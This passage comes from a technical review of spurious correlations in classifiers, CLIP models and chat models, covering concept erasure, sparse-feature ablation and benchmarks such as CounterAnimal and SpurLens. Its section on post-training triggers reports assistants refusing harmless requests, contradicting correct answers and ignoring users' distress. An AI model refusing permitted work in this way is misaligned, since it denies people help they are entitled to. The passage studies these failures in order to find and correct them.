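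Worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points, while accuracy for people with both lipstick and earrings fell by 11. Accuracy fell in the subgroups where the attribute had helped the model predict correctly. This is a good trade-off for a developer concerned with the worst-off subgroup.

In another experiment, Khani and Liang replaced identity words, such as "gay" or "black", with a neutral token in comments that a model had to label as toxic or not. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of the drop on toxic comments occurred because annotators had labeled sentences such as "username is gay" as toxic.

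An attribute can be useful when the core features are noisy, as in the earlier two-feature model. Khani and Liang prove that removing it can hurt accuracy even when the core features determine the answer perfectly. Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the attribute is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

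- Without the attribute, the rule is ŷ = 2z₁, which ignores z₂.
- With the attribute, the rule is ŷ = z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Substituting for s gives ŷ = 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is 2, the rule with the attribute is exactly right, although the training example contained no information about z₂. When z₂ varies, removing the attribute makes predictions worse if α is between 0 and 4, better if α is below 0 or above 4, and leaves the error unchanged if α is exactly 0 or 4. The effect comes from having too few examples to determine the weights, and it shrank as the training set grew in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits.

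As on UrbanCars, reducing reliance on one attribute can increase reliance on another. In a linear example with two attributes, removing one raised the weight of the other from 2/3 to 1. In CelebA, removing an input for hair colour reduced accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%, because the model relied more on earrings. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-W, is named after this effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

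Retraining doesn't always lower accuracy. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s by adding noise to the regions outside the core features in randomly chosen batches and penalizing sensitivity to those regions. Core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 74.4% to 75.0%.

Another option is to vary the attribute during training instead of removing it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* separates birds from their backgrounds and recombines them at random. Its bird detector needed rough hand-made masks for only 287 images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2% even when the training set contained no birds on the wrong background, compared with 33.4% for ERM. Waterbirds suits this method unusually well because its test images are also birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Natural photographs of birds in unusual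 places may differ more from the recombined training images.

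## What does removing an attribute from a model's internal representation show?

Researchers can avoid the masks and artefacts of image editing by removing the attribute from the representation instead. They usually still need attribute labels for some examples to locate the attribute in the representation.

### Projecting out a direction

The simplest method treats the attribute as a direction in the space of representations.

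1. Compute the average representation of the examples with the attribute, m₁, and of those without it, m₀.
2. Take the vector of length 1 that points from one average to the other: w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖.
3. Subtract each representation's component along that vector: z̃ = z − (z · w) w.
4. Pass z̃ to the original last layer, and compare the accuracy in each subgroup before and after.

The last layer has to stay fixed because the test concerns the existing classifier. Retraining it, as DFR does, would produce a new one.

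In the earlier two-feature model, removing the spurious feature s leaves the 2:1 rule with only the core feature c. Accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1% in the majority subgroups and rises from 9.0% to 84.1% in the minority ones. These changes show that s supported correct predictions in the majority and wrong ones in the minority. Average accuracy falls by ten points, which alone would suggest only that the removal did harm. The rise in the minority is also harder to dismiss as a side effect than the fall in the majority, because general damage to the representation would normally lower accuracy in every subgroup.

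### When the direction contains the class

These figures assume that w points exactly along s. The first two steps don't find that direction when the attribute correlates with the label, because each average then also reflects the mix of classes:

m_a = Σ_y P(y | a) m_{y,a}

Here m_{y,a} is the average representation of examples with label y and attribute value a. In the two-feature model, 95% of the examples with a = +1 also have the label +1, so their average core feature is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The averages for a = +1 and a = −1 differ by 4 in s and by 1.8 in c. Subtracting the component along the direction of this difference leaves only a multiple of 4c − 1.8s, in which the attribute counts as evidence against the class it usually accompanies. The table shows the accuracy of the 2:1 rule in per cent.

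| Removed from the representation | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7 | 9.0 | 94.2 |
| The spurious feature | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| The direction between the two averages | 53.6 | 95.8 | 55.7 |

A developer who saw only the last row would greatly overestimate how much the majority's accuracy depends on the attribute. Estimating the direction separately within each class avoids this error in this model, because examples with the same label differ on average only in s.

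### The Ablation Gap

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, turn the projection into a score. They compute the drop in accuracy for the examples with the attribute (ΔAcc_R) and for those without it (ΔAcc_U), and define

Ablation Gap = |ΔAcc_R − ΔAcc_U|

The Ablation Gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group the projection hurts. If the projection lowers accuracy by 20 points for men and raises it by 10 for women, the gap is 30, and it is still 30 if the effects are swapped. The score can also miss reliance altogether. In the two-feature model, removing s lowers accuracy by the same 10.1 points in both attribute groups, because each contains 95% majority and 5% minority examples, so the Ablation Gap is zero. Comparing the majority with the minority instead would give a gap of 90 points.

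Deng and colleagues measured the gap on CelebA and UrbanCars for networks trained with ERM and with methods that reduce reliance on spurious attributes. On CelebA, JTT had a gap of 55.5 points, yet its worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 43.9% for ERM. A large gap therefore doesn't imply poor performance on the worst subgroup. Deng and colleagues report no signed changes for these networks and say that the gap can't show whether the classifier exploited gender or gender interfered with it.

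They also warn that the direction may carry class information. About 24% of the women in CelebA's training set are blond, but only 2% of the men, so the direction between the average man and the average woman probably includes hair colour. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate for both men and women, and the projection removes so much hair colour information that the classifier answers "not blond" for everyone. It would then be right for 98% of men and 76% of women, giving an Ablation Gap of 22 points even if it had never relied on gender.

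In another experiment, Deng and colleagues added a watermark to ImageNet training images with a probability of one half. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another with a penalty on the distance, within each class, between the average representations of images with and without the watermark. With the penalty, the Ablation Gap fell from 0.161 to 0.001, presumably as a fraction of 1. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because the penalty brings together the averages that define the direction. More convincingly, accuracy on a test of the watermark's effect rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 76.0%.

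### Linear concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee for this kind of removal in *LEACE*. No linear predictor of an attribute can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every value of the attribute has the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average representation, and is therefore the same for every group. Under a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average output, so the predictor can't do better than giving everyone that output.

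The simple projection also makes the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the representations:

r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the representations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

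LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readout. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 when the attribute is absent, and is −1 or +1 equally often when it is present. The coordinate averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the coordinate reveals the attribute perfectly. The later layers of a deep network can compute such nonlinear functions.

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the representations that BERT, a language model, computed for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For each profession, they measured bias as the difference between the share of women and the share of men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. The root mean square of this difference across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the altered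 representations.

One possible explanation comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, who show that equal averages overall conflict with equal averages within each class. If the attribute made no difference to the averages within two classes, the overall averages for the two attribute values would differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(M₁ − M₀)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the first class among examples with and without the attribute, and M₁ and M₀ are the average representations of the two classes. This is zero only if the attribute and the class are uncorrelated or the two classes have the same average, in which case a linear classifier has no signal left to tell them apart. A method that equalises the overall averages and keeps the classes separable must therefore leave the attribute linearly readable within at least one class.

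In the two-feature model, LEACE leaves the same single coordinate as the simple projection, so the last row of the table above applies to it too. The two attribute values have the same overall average on that coordinate, but within a class their averages are still 1.64 standard deviations apart, and the coordinate distinguishes them with an AUC of 0.88.

He and colleagues found such traces after LEACE in all four of the image models they tested on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. They also tested chest X-rays, with pneumothorax as the label and a chest tube as the attribute. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Testing only across all patients would have suggested successful removal, because a classifier trying to detect tubes there did worse than one that knew only the diagnosis. Equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead recovered most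 of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, but this method leaves the overall link between tube and diagnosis in place. He and colleagues accept this because their aim is to protect privacy, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can already use it to guess who has a tube.

### Presence and use

Researchers often train a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute from a representation. A successful probe shows that the attribute is present, but the original classifier may not use it. In the two-feature model, a probe can predict the attribute from s with 97.7% accuracy, but the core-only rule gives s a weight of zero, so removing s changes none of the rule's predictions.

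A CelebA network that Deng and colleagues trained with group DRO is a real example of this difference. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, yet a probe predicted gender from its representation with 92.5% accuracy, about as well as from an ERM network's (93.2%). When Deng and colleagues froze the network and trained a new last layer on the usual unbalanced data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as with the ERM network (40.0%). Information that does little harm in one classifier can therefore harm another built on the same representation. Adding their penalty to group DRO raised the new layer's worst-group accuracy to 64.1% and lowered the probe's accuracy to 72.2%. The probe was still much more accurate than always guessing "female", which would be correct for about 58% of the training images.

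The layers where an attribute is easiest to detect can also differ from those where the model uses it most. In BERT, probes predict a word's part of speech best from the earlier layers, but removing that information with LEACE did the most damage in layer 11. An older method had its largest effect in layer 6, but it probably destroyed much other information too, since it removed 360 dimensions where LEACE removed 17.

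Belrose and colleagues controlled for this kind of damage by also testing the removal of random directions. When they removed part of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the loss at 0.69. A less precise method of removing part of speech raised it to 3.24, so the model's measured reliance on part of speech depends heavily on how much else the method removes.

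### SHIFT: a person chooses what to remove

All these methods need examples with attribute labels. SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replaces the labels with a person's judgement. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a representation as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input:

z ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(z) v_i

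Each direction v_i is a sparse feature, f_i(z) is its strength, and b is a constant. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female names. SHIFT has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature most and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
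3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the label could have meant either profession or gender. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender. They inspected 67 sparse features and judged 55 irrelevant. The gender column in the table gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means no relation. All figures are in per cent.

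| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 sparse features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the signed changes can be calculated from the first two columns. After the ablation, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 92.5% on male professors and female nurses, and rose from 24.5% to 84.5% on female professors and male nurses. This pattern matches the one in the two-feature model and is strong evidence that the classifier had relied on gender. Choosing the features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with labels.

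The experiment favoured SHIFT, however. Marks and colleagues had planted the gender correlation, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features, and gender is easy to recognise in text. Someone who didn't suspect an attribute might well have judged some of its features relevant. The autoencoders also didn't capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the representations, and SHIFT can't remove an attribute that lies in this remainder.

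### Can sparse features be trusted?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. A program trains a biased classifier, sets to zero the sparse features most closely tied to the spurious attribute, and measures how much accuracy on the intended label improves. The program finds those features with a probe trained to predict the attribute, according to *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The score therefore requires attribute labels and doesn't test the human judgement that makes SHIFT suitable for hidden subgroups.

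The score also seems to be a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial data built from 16,384 known features. An autoencoder given the correct features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The score's rank correlation with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true features was 0.65 when ten features were removed, but −0.64 when 500 were removed. On a real language model, the ten-feature score fell during training for two of four autoencoders. Chanin advises against using the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, consider existing autoencoder benchmarks on language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart.

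These results don't refute SHIFT, since an ablation can fix a classifier even if the score ranks autoencoders badly. Two earlier findings that Chanin cites raise more serious doubts about the method. First, when researchers trained the same autoencoder with different random seeds, only about 30% of the features recurred, so a person using SHIFT could have to judge a largely different list of features after each training run. The outcome might still be similar if different features captured the same information. Second, autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including automated interpretability. A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature as described. Marks and colleagues could check their choices against a balanced test set with gender labels. Without such a set, a developer can see which predictions an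 ablation changes, but not whether accuracy in the hidden subgroup has improved.

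## How are these failures measured in vision-language and language models?

Marks and colleagues could test SHIFT because they had built the training set and knew that every professor in it was a man. Nobody outside the developer knows the data behind a large pretrained model as well. OpenAI has not released the 400 million captioned pictures it used to train CLIP. LAION, a public collection with up to two billion pairs in the versions discussed below, is too large to label by hand. Researchers therefore have no ready count of subgroups such as polar bears on grass, as they do for waterbirds on land.

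These models also have no fixed list of classes. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases the user chooses, such as "a photo of a flamingo". A chat model answers whatever question the user types. A subgroup is therefore a type of image, such as flamingos in flight, or a type of prompt, such as questions about who invented something.

The older benchmarks can still reveal associations that a model already has. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 88.3% for waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% for landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. These gaps are smaller than those of a network trained on Waterbirds with ERM, but CLIP had not been trained on the benchmark's 95% correlation between bird type and background.

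### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal is a set of 13,100 natural photographs designed to expose CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it in four steps, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*.

1. Collect the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. The animals are ImageNet classes.
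2. Remove mislabelled, damaged and unclear photographs by hand.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph, choosing from 14 options such as water, snow and grass.
4. Measure how accurately one CLIP model classifies each animal on each background. If accuracy varies by more than five points, keep the background with the highest accuracy as "easy" and the one with the lowest as "hard".

This left 45 animals. The model used to select the backgrounds, a small transformer called ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs, had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. It recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, but they selected the backgrounds by the model's accuracy and did not count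 how often each appears in the training data.

The table gives results for some of the models tested. In the model names, B, L and bigG indicate increasing size, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. The last column is the error rate on hard backgrounds divided by the error rate on easy ones, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and training data | Easy, % | Hard, % | Drop, points | Error ratio |
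|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, LAION-400M (selecting model) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP L/14, DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
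| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

### Is a test chosen with one model fair to others?

Choosing the best and worst backgrounds for one model exaggerates that model's drop, because some of the differences between backgrounds are due to chance. An average class has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs. At 60% accuracy, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about six points, so a class could pass the five-point threshold by chance. The model used to choose the backgrounds has the largest drop of all the CLIP models, six to eight points more than models of the same size trained on other data. Wang, Lin and colleagues left out this size and this training set when they analysed the effect of scale.

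The drops for the other models are too large and consistent to be due to chance, but the photographs themselves may explain them. If the hard group for some animal contains more photographs where the animal is distant or awkwardly posed, every model will do worse on that group. The ranking test in *Spuriosity Rankings* had the same problem.

Other features of an image often change with the background. For example, a vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky and folded in a tree. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CounterAnimal's drops mainly to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the background's role more directly with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classification. The gap was about 10 points for one strong CLIP model and 6 for another, with or without OCCAM, so the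 background can't be the only cause.

The comparison with ImageNet models is the least fair. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust than CLIP to the attributes in CounterAnimal, but they intended the set to target CLIP. They had criticized earlier benchmarks for targeting the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which made CLIP look good, and CounterAnimal reverses that advantage. ImageNet models also learned from labelled examples of exactly these 1,000 classes, yet still lost 8 to 20 points. The results are good evidence that many CLIP models share weaknesses on particular groups of photographs, but weak evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than other models do.

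### Do captions protect a model?

A caption can mention both the animal and its surroundings, so training on captions might help a model to separate the two. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They analyse a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and data much like those of the earlier two-feature model. The core feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation σ_c. The spurious one has mean ±μ and standard deviation σ_s, and its sign agrees with the label with probability p. If the spurious feature is strong enough, less noisy than the core one and almost perfectly correlated with the label, accuracy where the two disagree is at most about Φ(κ), where

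κ = (σ_c² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ_c²)² σ_c² + (2μp − 1)² σ_s²)

With σ_c = 1, σ_s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 0.95, κ is −0.33 and accuracy is at most about 37%. A companion formula gives an accuracy of at least 97% where the two agree.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. Training with captions gave no worthwhile advantage over ordinary supervised training when the colours changed, even if the captions named the background colour. Both results concern simple cases with one dominant spurious attribute. Web captions are more varied and may help more when they describe objects in many different settings.

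### Searching for cues in chat models

Multimodal chat models take an image and a question as input and answer in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for objects or backgrounds that affect whether such a model reports seeing a given object. It starts from a list of named candidates, whereas Domino compares image and text vectors to describe errors a model has already made.

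1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object. Further questions to GPT-4 remove candidates that are part of the object, hard to see or easily mistaken for it.
2. An object detector, OWLv2, searches every image for every remaining candidate. An image's score for a candidate is the detector's highest confidence that it is present, or zero if it finds none.
3. For each candidate, SpurLens takes the images with the highest and lowest scores, 50 or 100 of each depending on the dataset. All of them contain the object.
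4. The chat model answers three differently worded yes/no questions about whether the object is in each image.
5. The gap is the share of "yes" answers with the cue minus the share without it. SpurLens reports the candidate with the largest gap.

A second run uses images that don't contain the object, so every "yes" is a false report. The table gives the results for COCO, a set of everyday photographs, as percentages averaged over its classes. Hosseini and colleagues calculated the random gap by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap.

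| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without | Gap | Random gap | False reports, with cue | False reports, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 10.5 | – | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

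More than half of each recognition gap could come from trying many rankings and reporting the best. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues, Qwen2-VL's gap of 5.9 points was barely above the random baseline of 5.3. Choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half would remove this bias. Human annotators largely agreed with the detector about which images showed a cue, and gaps recalculated from their labels correlated at 0.99 with the originals. This confirms that the detector finds the cues, but it doesn't address the bias from picking the largest gap.

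### Baby pacifiers and teething toys

In the most striking result, from a subset of ImageNet, the models recognised a baby pacifier far more often when the photograph also scored high for "teething toy". The gap was 72.0 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, 65.3 for Qwen3.5, 75.3 for Llama 3.2, 40.0 for LLaVA 1.6 and 72.7 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's gap amounts to 109 more "yes" answers out of 150, which is too large to attribute to chance.

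A detector asked to find a teething toy may respond to the pacifier itself. The ranking would then separate clear pictures of pacifiers from unclear ones and have little to do with teething toys. The class is also broader than "pacifier" suggests. ImageNet originally called it "nipple", which includes the teat of a feeding bottle, so a model is correct to answer that a photograph showing only a bottle contains no pacifier. Checking the 50 lowest-ranked photographs by eye would resolve much of this uncertainty. A stronger test would remove the toy from photographs that show both a toy and a pacifier.

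### Better evidence that a cue matters

The attribute in Waterbirds is fixed in advance, so there is no need to choose among many cues. Hosseini and colleagues gave three chat models a definition of "waterbird" and asked whether each picture contained one. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
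|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 22.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 29.1 |

Water backgrounds made every model more likely to answer "yes" for both kinds of bird, as expected if the models treat water as evidence of a waterbird. Hosseini and colleagues warn that the artificial pictures may confuse chat models for other reasons, but every picture in the comparison has a pasted bird. The "yes" rates are more informative than the worst-group accuracies. LLaVA's worst-group accuracy of 13.2%, for example, partly reflects a general reluctance to answer "yes" that is unrelated to the background.

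Blond men used to be the worst-performing subgroup on CelebA, but they no longer are. When asked whether the person had blond hair, Qwen2-VL was right for 96.6% of blond men but only 74.8% of women without blond hair. Some of the errors on these women may be disagreements over ambiguous hair colours, but a developer who checked only blond men would miss them all.

Researchers also have to check false reports against the images, because labels can miss objects that are present. COCO's annotators marked all 80 of its object types, and Hosseini and colleagues left out three classes with many unmarked objects. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a picture can contain an object and still be counted as not containing it. For the class "pole", the presence of a street raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of supposedly false reports by 52 percentage points, but most streets do have poles, so some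 of those reports may have been correct.

Another experiment gave models COCO images without the parts that covered the object. Three open models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of images with a cue and in about 15% of those without one. Users can't easily correct this with instructions. On HardImageNet, naming the strongest cue in the question and adding that it did not prove the object was present changed the recognition gap from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL, from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama and from 6.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA. The image representation seems to be part of the cause, since simple classifiers trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder had an average gap of 8.2 points.

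The effect also extends beyond yes/no questions. When Qwen2-VL described COCO images in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of images with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### Triggers in language models

In MultiNLI, a negation word could push a model towards the label "contradiction". In a language model that works as an assistant, an incidental feature of the prompt can trigger a type of behaviour, such as writing code or refusing to help. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such triggers to post-training, when developers teach a text-predicting model to behave as an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a chunk share a style, the model may learn to produce that chunk's behaviour in response to the style.

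For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question led it to contradict itself.

Murray and colleagues search for such failures with a program called SURF. It needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour and access to the model's answers.

1. Start with a large list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". A language model extracted them from the prompts in a public training set.
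2. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. Collect the target model's answers. A judge, also a language model, scores each from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Give each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it.
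5. Draw the next attributes in proportion to these weights, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

About 15 searches run in parallel to explore different kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of the final 75 prompts for which the judge found a clear failure. For example, "Analytic" means attending only to the task when the user is in distress.

| Model | Refuses harmless request | Wrongly contradicts | Analytic | Needless code | Needless maths |
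|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These rates do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Fifteen searches of five rounds each would test 27,000 prompts, so a model that failed on only 0.3% of them could fill all 75 places with failures. A model that scores 0% can still fail. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for needless code, but in one of the paper's examples it turned a list of everyday "if" sentences into a Python program.

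However, the failures recur when the prompts are reworded. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. For failures other than needless maths, the average rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording. The prompts therefore represent small groups of similar inputs on which a model often fails, much like slices of an image dataset.

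### From the trigger back to the data

Tracing a failure to its source requires the training data, which the companies behind the leading models don't publish. Murray and colleagues therefore used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 made by the institute Ai2. The 940,000 examples used in the first stage of its post-training are public. Their second program, TURF, assigns ten attributes to each training prompt and each training response, then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. For a given failure, TURF identifies the attributes that make the response wrong and finds the 1,000 most similar attributes among the training responses. It then counts which attributes the corresponding prompts share. Of the failing prompt's attributes, the one with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

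Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt was merely formal in tone. TURF's top match was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The 85% figure is better evidence than the count of 831 because it directly measures how often the word accompanied a coding task. The count would be unremarkable if most prompts in the whole collection were formal.

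The strongest evidence comes from retraining. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says that they didn't invent it. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did invent. In the terms used for image benchmarks, the form of the question is the spurious attribute, and questions with a true premise are the missing subgroup. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model without the 250 examples, or with added questions that had true premises, it rejected fewer true facts but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

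In a test similar to an image ablation, they also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for short answers. The rewritten questions did not ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The control, Qwen2-7B, changed little on the same questions, so the rewriting had not simply made them harder.

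### Does scale remove the problem?

Larger CLIP models do better on hard backgrounds. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop on CounterAnimal is 20.0 points for B/16 and 10.6 for bigG. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing true members of a class from images that show only a spurious cue.

But bigG makes about half as many errors as B/16 on easy backgrounds too, and a hard background still almost doubles its error rate. Error ratios can understate progress when the weaker model makes many errors, so the odds of a correct answer are a useful check. For B/16, the odds are 2.4 times as high on easy backgrounds as on hard ones, and for bigG they are 2.1 times as high. Scale has therefore reduced errors on both kinds of background, with only a modest further gain on the hard ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues report a more favourable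 result for large models when they compare accuracy on hard backgrounds with the accuracy predicted from easy ones.

Increasing the LAION training set from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for B/16 and 1.6 for L/14. This small effect fits the earlier two-feature model, in which even unlimited data with the same correlation does not change the rule that is best on average. Filtering helped more, as an L/14 model trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered set half the size of LAION-2B, had a drop of 9.4 points instead of 16.0.

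Newer and larger chat models don't improve consistently either. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3.5, the recognition gap fell from 15.2 to 10.5 points on COCO but rose from 6.7 to 13.8 on the ImageNet subset. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their gaps to rank models, since the cues were selected separately for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on refusals and contradictions, but worse on needless code and on ignoring distress. The most advanced language models in these comparisons are from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 generation, so we can't tell from these results how the stronger models released later in 2026 behave.

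A larger training set doesn't necessarily weaken a bad correlation. The 250 questions about false inventions made up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's examples, but they provided almost all of the model's training on questions of that form.
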